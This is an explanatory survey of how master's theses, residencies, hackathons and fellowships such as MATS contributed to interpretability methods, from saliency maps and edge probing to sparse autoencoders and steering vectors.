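# How student projects and short research programs shaped interpretability research

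## What interpretability studies, and how short projects are organized

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network behaves, often by examining its internal workings. A neural network is a program that learns its abilities from data, so developers can build one without knowing how it reaches its answers. Students and newcomers have done much of this research through master's theses, internships, weekend hackathons, and fellowships lasting a few months.

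Researchers disagree about how short projects affected the field. Some credit them with building it, since they produced methods that others took up and trained many of the people who now work in it. Others think the short timelines steered the field toward easy problems, because someone with ten weeks will pick a question they can answer in that time. Defenders of small models hold that simple networks were the right place to start, regardless of project length. A fourth group thinks project length influenced the choice of topics less than the rewards that universities and AI companies offer. The first two views are compatible, since a program can produce a useful method without addressing the hard questions. The second and fourth compete more directly because they give different causes for the same choice of topics.

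### One sentence inside a transformer

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, finishes the sentence "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to" with "Bob", as most English speakers would. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, used this sentence to advertise a research program in 2022, because its researchers had just worked out a good part of how the model completes it.

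GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. It has about 124 million parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the parameters as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step to produce an output.

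The model first cuts the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), thirteen of them here, and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. The lists then pass through twelve layers, one after another, and each layer adds something to every list. A layer has two kinds of parts:

- Attention heads, twelve to a layer, carry information between positions. At the final "to", a head can draw on all the earlier words, weight some of them more heavily than others, and copy something over.
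- Neurons work on one position at a time. Each one takes a weighted sum of the numbers there and puts out something close to zero unless the sum is large enough.

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. "Bob" scores higher than "Alice".

The 768 numbers do not come with labels like "repeated name", so researchers talk about features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, usually as directions in its activations. One feature could be that a word is a name, and another could be that the name has already occurred. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units that do not break down into simpler independent factors. They call the notion "central yet elusive" and allow for features that match no human concept.

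A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one identifiable task. For the apple sentence, the circuit consists mainly of attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "Alice" occurs twice, others pass this on to the end of the sentence, and a last group copies the other name. The Redwood researchers highlighted their surprise that the model sometimes copies a pointer, meaning the position of the relevant information, as well as the information itself.

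### More features than neurons

Neurons often seem to stand for more than one thing, which makes it hard to explain a network by listing what each neuron represents. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

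A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so a network can represent more than *n* features. This causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. If features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input, two overlapping features seldom appear together and interference stays low.

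Anthropic researchers showed this in 2022 with a toy model, a very small network that they trained on an artificial task so that they could analyze it completely. The input **x** is a list of features, most of them usually zero. The network squeezes **x** into a shorter list **h** and then tries to restore it:

**h** = W**x**

**x′** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

Here W is a table of learned weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, **b** is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the sum of aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all inputs and features, where aᵢ is the importance of feature i.

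In one example, a network has to represent five features with only two numbers. When all the features are present most of the time, it keeps the two most important ones and drops the rest. As the features become sparser, it packs in four, as two pairs whose members point in opposite directions, and eventually all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The ReLU step removes much of the error from this packing.

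So superposition can happen, but how much of it happens in a real language model is a separate question. Bereska and Gavves mention two other ways a neuron could come to respond to both cats and cars. The features may be at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons, or random noise during training may spread a single feature over several neurons. Still, the idea that features are overlapping directions shaped a lot of later work, including sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features) and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior).

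### Observing a model and intervening on it

One way to study the apple sentence is to record the activations and look for patterns. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A successful probe suggests that the activations contain this information, but it can't show that the network uses it. Researchers need proper controls even to conclude that the information is there. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that, without such controls, many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones.

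Intervening gives stronger evidence. Suppose a researcher suspects that one head influences the model's answer. The researcher changes the second "Alice" to "Bob", so that the right answer becomes "Alice", runs the model and saves that head's activations. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, replacing only that head's activations with the saved ones. If the model's preference moves from "Bob" toward "Alice", the head carries information that affects the choice. This technique is called activation patching.

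Experiments like this require few resources, which largely explains why newcomers could do them. Researchers don't have to recruit subjects or wait for cells to grow. Redwood Research required no prior experience in interpretability, only some programming and linear algebra, and particularly welcomed people who had done empirical work in fields such as economics, biology or physics.

But interventions can also mislead, because removing a part may have little effect even if the model normally uses it. When Redwood's researchers removed the influence of the circuit they had found, the model still did the task surprisingly well because other heads changed their behavior and compensated. The researchers could not explain why those heads changed.

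Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. One Redwood researcher said that hunches about what a part does are easy to come by but hard to test well, because a hunch is often half right and a crude test will reject it too early. On a short project, testing is likely to run short of time.

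### Two communities and one word

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of posts about image models that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that count most toward a classifier's decision. Trust in those maps was falling, and Olah wanted a name that would distinguish his work from them. After Olah and others moved to Anthropic, the group turned to language models in 2021 and defined its aim as reverse engineering them, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

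This was new in computer vision but much less so in natural language processing, where academics had been publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks since at least 2016. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and a track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics from 2020. They had already studied attention patterns, single neurons and probes, and some had backed up their findings with interventions.

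The second community came mostly from outside that field, and sometimes from outside machine learning. Many of its members feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they wrote mainly on forums and in chat groups, and many academics didn't know the community existed.

When the two groups did meet, the academics were irritated at first. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, and others talked of reinvention and rediscovery. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the academic side, which may bias their account of the newcomers' blind spots, though they thank Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, for comments. They also credit the newcomers with making the field popular.

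The word "mechanistic" became less precise in the process. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, while a looser one covers any study of a network's internals. The word can also mean any work the newer community produces, or all interpretability research. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field shows how far the meaning had drifted. It classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique.

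Whether short projects built the field depends on which field is meant. Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with senior mentors, a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Short programs were therefore close to central for the community that grew up around Olah's term, "mechanistic interpretability." But academic natural language processing had its own interpretability literature years before MATS existed.

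### How long the projects last, and what they can spend

Universities set the length of a project in their rules. Under the University of Zurich's *Master's Thesis in Informatics* (2024), students have at most six months, a late thesis fails, and a student who fails may try once more on a new topic. Rules like these mean students almost have to practice project-sized scoping (choosing a question because a thesis or short program leaves time to finish it). The University of Amsterdam's *Study programme* for its master's in AI reserves 36 of the second year's 60 credits for the thesis, which students write with a research group or at a company.

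Undergraduates get less time. The University of Cambridge offered paid eight-week AI placements in the summer of 2026, and NJIT's *Application Instructions* for a summer program in New Jersey specify ten weeks at forty hours a week.

Companies have offered longer stays. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* takes bachelor's, master's and doctoral students for 12 to 24 weeks. Google's residency lasted a year, and it grew from 27 people in 2016 to nearly 100 by 2019, according to Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*. Google Research's *The Google Brain Residency Program* reported that the first class had published more than 30 papers by the end of its year. OpenAI started a six-month salaried residency in April 2022. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) reported that the program still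 lasted six months and had places for people from fields like physics and neuroscience.

The AI safety community added shorter formats. Alignment Jam (2023) ran a 48-hour interpretability hackathon that January and received 15 submissions, one of which reported finding a single neuron in GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) that encodes the word "an". REMIX, the program that Redwood advertised with the apple sentence, ran for a month in the winter of 2022–23. Redwood planned for 30 to 50 people, who would work on behaviors it had reason to think were tractable. The first week was for training, and participants were supposed to be replicating some of the results on Bob and Alice by that Friday.

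| Format and example | Length | Supervision | Computing | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate project, University of Cambridge | 8 weeks | A researcher and a doctoral student | University machines | Work on one AI project |
| Master's thesis, University of Zurich | Up to 6 months | A professor, sometimes with co-supervisors | University machines | Thesis and oral defense |
| Doctoral internship, Google DeepMind | 12–24 weeks | A host team | Company machines | Work on the team's research |
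| Company residency, OpenAI and Google Research | 6 or 12 months | Company research teams | Company machines | Work on active projects, often papers |
| Hackathon, Alignment Jam | 48 hours | Opening talk and starter templates | None announced | Report by a team of 2–6 |
| Month-long program, Redwood Research | 1 month or more | Redwood staff and team leaders | Redwood's software, mostly on one small model | A tested explanation of a model behavior |
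| Fellowship, MATS | 10–12 weeks, plus an optional 6–12 months | A mentor and a research manager | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks | Research plan and poster |

Many MATS fellows have most of a year to work, although their projects are often described as ten-week projects. The research phase lasted ten weeks in the summer 2024 cohort, but MATS (2026) reports that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, which accounts for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. Anyone arguing that ten weeks is too short for hard problems has to account for these fellows.

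The formats differ in funding at least as much as in length. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, most of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that run neural networks, for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers online. Allen and Taufer still cited those figures in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* in November 2026. A MATS fellow on a technical track can now spend around $44,000 on computing in twelve weeks, about half the price Khandelwal and colleagues give for a machine with four A100s, a high-end GPU. Anthropic's four-month fellowship provides a similar monthly allowance, about $15,000 according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

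None of this matters for the apple sentence, because GPT-2 small runs on a laptop. Budget starts to matter with larger models, and some of those are closed no matter how much a project can spend. Anthropic tells its fellows to expect to work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces. A public interface to a company's model normally returns text but not activations, so a fellow who wants to patch an attention head needs a model whose parameters anyone can download.

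## Theses, residencies and summer workshops before 2021

Junior researchers were developing interpretability methods well before MATS and similar fellowships existed. An Oxford group that included a student finishing his doctorate introduced saliency maps, and a resident at Google later worked out how to test them. In 2018, a six-week summer workshop contributed to a large set of probing experiments, and an MIT undergraduate helped show that editing a single neuron could change the tense of a translation.

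### Saliency maps at the end of a doctorate

In 2012 a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, won the ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Hardly anyone could explain how the network did it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) argued that without that knowledge, building better networks came down to trial and error.

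Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took up a narrow part of the problem. Given a photo and a class such as "dog", they wanted to know which pixels affect the network's dog score the most. If the score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would give the answer. A deep network is far from linear, so they approximated it with a weighted sum that is accurate only near one particular photo **I**₀:

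S(**I**) ≈ **w**ᵀ**I** + b, where **w** = ∂S/∂**I** at **I**₀

Here S is the class score, and each entry of **w** is the rate at which S changes with one color value of one pixel. A pixel's saliency is the largest absolute value of **w** across its color channels. Computing the saliencies takes a single backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation that training uses to adjust the weights.

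A bright pixel on the map is one where a small change would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this by entering the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. They treated the most salient 5% of pixels as object and the least salient 30% as background, used a color-based segmentation program to classify the rest, and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their system was trained only on class labels, without the object locations used to train the winner's. It still did better than the group's 2012 entry, which was trained on locations and had an error rate of 50.0%.

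So the maps do carry information about where the object is. Locating the object is a weaker result than explaining why the network chose "dog", especially since a segmentation program helped locate it. The gradient is also local, so if the score has leveled off, a pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient close to zero.

The saliency map paper dates from the last months of Karen Simonyan's doctorate at Oxford or the first weeks after it. The paper appeared in December 2013, and Oxford's archive lists his thesis as deposited on November 29. Calling the paper a thesis project would be a slight stretch, because the thesis, *Large-Scale Learning of Discriminative Image Representations* (2013), covers image descriptors, face recognition and medical image search, and has no chapter on saliency maps and no paper on them in its publication list. His supervisor, Andrew Zisserman, was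 a coauthor of the paper, and Simonyan stayed at Oxford as a postdoc, according to Inflection AI, a company he later co-founded.

### A Google resident tests the maps

Plain gradient maps look noisy, and over the next few years researchers proposed many alternatives, such as Guided Backpropagation, often judging them by how convincing the pictures looked. An ordinary gradient passes backward through a ReLU only where the neuron was active. Guided Backpropagation also discards negative gradients at each ReLU, and the resulting pictures trace the outline of the object.

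Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether such pictures depended on the network at all. A footnote credits the work to the Google AI Residency Program, and Julius Adebayo was the one author with an MIT address among five with Google addresses. They proposed two tests:

- **Random weights.** Make a map for a trained network, replace the top layer's weights with random numbers, and make the map again. Continue downward until nothing the network learned is left. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change.
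- **Random labels.** Shuffle the labels in the training data and train a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. On new images this network can only guess. Its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

A medical example from the paper illustrates the second test. If a map of a CT scan looks the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, the map can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

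Plain gradients and GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of a classical edge detector, which uses no network or training data, and the images looked strikingly alike.

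Some methods were harder to evaluate. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. This multiplication keeps the image visible in the map whatever the gradient is. In the map for a photo of a junco, the bird was still recognizable after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero, a change that someone judging by eye would have missed.

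The 2013 method passed this test, which shows only that its maps depend on the model's weights. Researchers couldn't check whether the maps were correct because they had no correct map to compare them with.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Its experiments used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Both methods passed, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either. This weakens the case for the ranking of methods more than the idea behind the tests, since a map that ignores the weights is still useless for finding faults in a model. Researchers have kept using the weight test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*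 (2025). Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the 2018 paper as part of the skepticism about saliency that Olah was reacting to.

### Edge probing and a summer workshop

JSALT, formally the Frederick Jelinek Memorial Summer Workshop, brings researchers to Johns Hopkins University to work in teams on speech and language. JSALT's *The Sentence Representation Learning Team* describes the 2018 workshop as a six-week research summer camp. The team set out to improve how neural networks represent the meaning of sentences. Tenney, Xia and colleagues did part of the work for *What do you learn from context?* (2019) at the workshop. Nine of the paper's eleven authors also co-wrote *Looking for ELMo's Friends* (Bowman, Pavlick and colleagues, 2018), about ways of training sentence models other than language modeling.

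Ian Tenney, the first author, worked at Google. The paper lists its authors' institutions but not which authors were students, so it is better evidence about short programs than about students.

The models of the time turned each word into a vector that depended on the rest of the sentence. Tenney and colleagues wanted to know what information these vectors contain beyond that in ordinary word vectors, which ignore context. They called their method edge probing because it treats grammatical and semantic relations as labeled edges between parts of a sentence. For example, if a sentence describes someone eating strawberry ice cream, the probe receives the vectors for "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" and has to predict that the ice cream is the thing eaten.

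The language model stays frozen. A pooling step condenses each phrase into one fixed-length vector, and a two-layer classifier predicts the label. The probe receives only the vectors inside the two phrases, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must be encoded in those vectors.

The researchers ran this on four models, including ELMo, which reads text with recurrent networks, and BERT, a transformer from Google. As a baseline, they trained the same probe on vectors that carry no context. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

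| Task | ELMo without context | Full ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| Grammatical dependency | 80.4 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| Who did what to whom | 74.1 | 90.1 | 92.3 |
| Whether two mentions corefer | 75.3 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
| Properties such as awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 54.3 | 53.5 | 61.4 |
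| Relation between two things | 55.7 | 77.8 | 82.4 |

Context helped most with syntax and much less with finer points of meaning, such as whether someone who pushes something is aware of doing so. It also helped considerably with relations, but many of those are easy to guess from a keyword like "caused". When the researchers gave the context-free probe information about which words were in the sentence, it recovered more than 70% of ELMo's advantage on that task. The pronoun scores are too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

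Two further controls strengthen the syntax result. A version of ELMo with random weights above the word level beat the context-free baseline, so the architecture alone explains some of the gain, but the learned weights explain over 70%. A simple filter covering one word on either side closed 72% of the gap between the baseline and full ELMo, so most of what the probe found was local. However, ELMo's performance dropped much less than the filter's when the related words were far apart.

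### The objection from random labels

Four months after the edge probing paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe's own learning. If the vectors preserve the words of the sentence, a powerful enough classifier with enough data can learn any task from them, whether or not the language model computed the answers.

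Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Ran" might get tag 17 and keep it in every sentence. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can do well only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, so its selectivity, the gap between the two, was just 4.5. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did, lowering random accuracy to 80.6% and real accuracy only to 97.2%.

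Hewitt and Liang listed edge probing among the studies that used multilayer probes, though their own experiments covered only parts of speech and finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. The context-free baseline protects edge probing's main result fairly well from their criticism, since a probe that merely memorizes words could do so with context-free vectors too. The 13.6-point gain on dependencies therefore needs another explanation. Comparisons between models or layers are less reliable. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second but were more selective on the second, possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

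Control tasks also assume that only the probe can learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The suggested explanation was that the pretrained model can also help learn the random tags. Even so, a November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to models with seven and eight billion parameters.

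### An undergraduate edits neurons

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Anthony Bau, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues read their models' activations and also intervened on the models. Bau and Belinkov shared first authorship. MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope*, which covers a companion paper by the same six people, identifies Bau as an undergraduate and Belinkov as a postdoc.

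The method starts from the guess that a neuron is probably important if separately trained translation models all develop one that behaves the same way. The team trained 18 models, three for each of five target languages and three that reproduced the English. One of their rankings, which required no grammar labels, scored each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in another model.

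They then set neurons to zero while a model translated from English to Spanish. Erasing the top-ranked 50 of 500 neurons lowered the model's BLEU score, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. Some of the important neurons tracked recognizable properties, such as a word's position in the sentence or whether it was inside parentheses. One responded in opposite ways to present-tense and past-tense verbs, including irregular ones like "held".

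The team also changed translations by editing neurons. To change tense, they computed a neuron's average activation for past and for present tense, then fixed its activation at a value on the line through those two averages. Editing one neuron turned past into present 67% of the time and present into past 49% of the time. The best results were 37% for grammatical number, using five neurons, and 21% for gender. Values that were too extreme produced nonsense. At one setting, "The interested parties" became "Gran útil" in Spanish, roughly "great useful", which is singular, as intended, but meaningless.

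Bau and colleagues suspected that number and gender were spread over more neurons than tense was. That would fit the later view of features as directions that needn't line up with neurons. Researchers later used steering vectors to apply the same kind of edit to whole directions. The companion paper, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2019), extended the neuron analysis to language models.

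These translation models were recurrent networks, and the team left transformers for future work. Six years later, Ruiz Wilson (2024), a master's student in Barcelona, studied a transformer in *Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model* and found the neurons in its final feed-forward layer highly interpretable.

### Full-sized models and modest questions

Adebayo's and Tenney's teams could download existing models, while Simonyan's and Bau's trained their own from established designs, so none of them had to invent one. Each project applied one kind of measurement that was easy to repeat. Tenney and colleagues could add BERT to their paper after the first version because the probe uses only a model's vectors.

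This also helps explain how newcomers could get results in months, though the timing is only partly documented. The workshop lasted six weeks and covered part of the edge probing work. The residency lasted a year, and Adebayo and three of his coauthors had published a paper on saliency maps' insensitivity to weights before *Sanity Checks* came out in October 2018. These projects succeeded, so they don't show how often short projects failed.

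These projects suggest that a short project does not have to use a toy model. Simonyan's network made slightly fewer errors than a single copy of the network behind the 2012 breakthrough (17.7% against 18.2%, allowing five guesses per image). Inception v3, the main network in the sanity checks, was a full ImageNet classifier, and BERT had recently set records across language tasks. The partial exceptions are Bau's recurrent networks, which were no longer the newest design, and the random-label test, which Adebayo and colleagues ran only on small networks for recognizing digits and clothes, probably because it required training from scratch, which takes more computation for larger networks.

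Someone with a few months could study a full-sized model partly because good models were public. Tenney and colleagues chose their four models because the weights and code were available, and in 2018 public models still included some of the best language models in existence. The projects also tried to explain little. A saliency map shows where a score is sensitive, and a probe shows what a classifier can read from a vector, but neither requires anyone to work out the algorithm the model uses. Reverse engineering a full-sized model completely would have been much harder.

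## Methods that came out of fellowship projects

Since 2022, people in fellowships have worked a lot on how to break a network into parts that each mean something, a problem that saliency maps and probes leave unsolved. Their results are the best evidence that short programs built the field. Fellows contributed to three notable methods: sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and transcoders. Anthropic has since used sparse autoencoders and a version of transcoders on its commercial models.

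Fellows contributed to these methods but didn't necessarily invent them. Experienced researchers helped develop each one, and academics had published similar work earlier. The people involved posted much of their progress on public forums, so it is easier than usual to work out who did what.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a long list, and researchers can see only the sum. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

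**c** = ReLU(M**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = Mᵀ**c**

The first line is the encoder. It takes an activation vector **x** from the language model and computes **c**, a list of how strongly each feature is present. M is a learned table with one row per feature, and **b** is a list of learned offsets. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's row by its strength and adds up the results to get **x̂**, a reconstruction of **x**. Training minimizes

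‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a number α that the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over many features and still reconstruct it.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation to explain is (1.2, 1.6). The first two features can produce it together with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, and the third can produce it alone with strength 2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the strengths add up to 2.8 for the first and 2 for the second. With α = 0.1, the losses are 0.28 and 0.20, so training favors using the single feature.

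The encoder produces this answer if the offsets are −1.6, −1.6 and 0. Multiplying the activation by the three rows gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Adding the offsets gives −0.4, 0 and 2, and the ReLU changes the −0.4 to 0.

The penalty also introduces a small error. Lowering the third feature's strength slightly below 2 reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error, so the loss is lowest at 2 − α/2, or 1.95. An SAE trained this way therefore tends to underestimate how strongly features are present.

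### Who had sparse autoencoders first

The mathematics comes from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding in the 1990s to study the visual cortex. Language researchers adopted it well before the fellowships did. *SPINE* (2017) used a sparse autoencoder to make word vectors easier to interpret, and tested the result with crowd workers. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues learned one dictionary for vectors from several transformer layers, using an older iterative algorithm instead of an autoencoder. Academics had therefore already published both parts of the later method, the sparse autoencoder and the application to transformers, in separate papers.

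Anthropic's work on toy models in September 2022 renewed interest in superposition and listed dictionary learning as one of three possible ways to deal with it. In December, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tried sparse autoencoders, about the simplest method available, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, so this step did not come from a fellowship.

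They tested the autoencoder on artificial activations built from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, so that they could check what it learned. They matched each true direction with the most similar learned one, then averaged the similarities. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered the true features. It still did so when they varied the sparsity penalty by almost a factor of ten or made the dictionary several times too large. On a small language model they had trained themselves, however, the results looked so different that they couldn't tell whether the method had worked.

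Anthropic researchers were already working on something very similar, but they had tried it only on simpler artificial data and on tiny networks that recognize digits.

In *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (June 2023), Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs repeated Conjecture's experiment on artificial data and released their own code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. They planned to continue "in the lead-up to SERI MATS", as MATS was then called, so the project began before the fellowship. They also mentioned that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had replicated the result.

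Two weeks later, in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023), they reported on a real but very small language model. The model had six layers and 32-dimensional activations, and it took about nine hours to train on four consumer graphics cards. Some of the features in one dictionary appeared almost unchanged in larger dictionaries, while others matched the features there no better than random directions would.

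The group also found a mistake in the original method. Conjecture's code divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary, so every change in size seemed to require a new α. Removing the division made the autoencoders much easier to tune. Sharkey later said that including the division had been "pretty silly" of him. Cunningham and Riggs ended their report by asking readers for a few thousand dollars to pay for automated scoring of the features.

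For the September paper, Cunningham and colleagues switched to Pythia, a family of public language models, using the versions with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training an autoencoder took less than an hour on one GPU. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 read passages where the feature was active and write a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

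By this measure, the features were easier to interpret than neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods. The advantage was clear in the early layers and had nearly disappeared by the last one. Many scores were low in absolute terms. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19.

The group also returned to the task of Bob, Alice and the apple. They patched individual features in Pythia-410M and needed fewer patches to change its answer than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This is better evidence than the descriptions because the researchers intervened on the model. But the SAEs missed a good deal. Replacing one layer's activations in the 70-million-parameter model with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

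Anthropic published its own results a few weeks later, on October 4. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a smaller language model in much greater detail.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia, with 70 and 410 million parameters | One-layer model, about 13 million parameters by an outside estimate |
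| Activations studied | Mainly the running totals that each layer adds to | The outputs of 512 neurons |
| Data for each autoencoder | 5–50 million activation vectors | 8 billion activation vectors |
| Encoder and decoder | Same weights | Separate weights |
| Features that stopped activating | Left alone | Reset during training |

The extra data let Bricken and colleagues train dictionaries of up to 131,072 features and see what changed as the dictionaries grew. For example, the smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary eight times as large had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into readable text.

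They also trained a second model from a different random starting point. A typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron. This suggests that the features reflect something about how such models represent text, although the two models had the same design and training data.

Robert Huben, one of Cunningham's coauthors, wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that both his team and Anthropic's had followed the Conjecture report, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues called their autoencoder similar to Conjecture's and described the outside work as an independent response to the toy models paper. Both accounts fit the dates. Conjecture published the first demonstration in this line of work, Cunningham's group published the first substantial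 results on public language models, and Anthropic worked in parallel throughout.

MATS was one of several contributors to the September paper, and it lists Cunningham as its only fellow on the project. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Riggs, Open Philanthropy supported Huben, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI, an open research group. Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research, supervised the project. He and his colleagues at Conjecture had developed the basic method, building on academic work on sparse coding. Cunningham and his peers fixed the penalty, moved to models that anyone could download, and measured whether the features were meaningful.

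These were real contributions, and MATS now counts 1,062 citations of the paper. But Anthropic would probably have published at about the same time without it. Sharkey guessed that even his own earlier report had sped up this line of research by only a tenth of a month to four months.

### From a maze to Llama 2

There is a stronger case that steering vectors came out of a fellowship. In early 2023, Alex Turner, a MATS mentor, worked with Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and Monte MacDiarmid on a 3.5-million-parameter network that moves a mouse through a maze. Other researchers had trained it to find cheese. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training, so in new mazes the mouse sometimes went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere.

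Turner suggested running the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. The team's report, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), explains this with two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the "cheese vector" is (1, 1). The real vector had 32,768 numbers and came from about halfway through the network. When the researchers subtracted it from the network's activations as the mouse moved around, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right.

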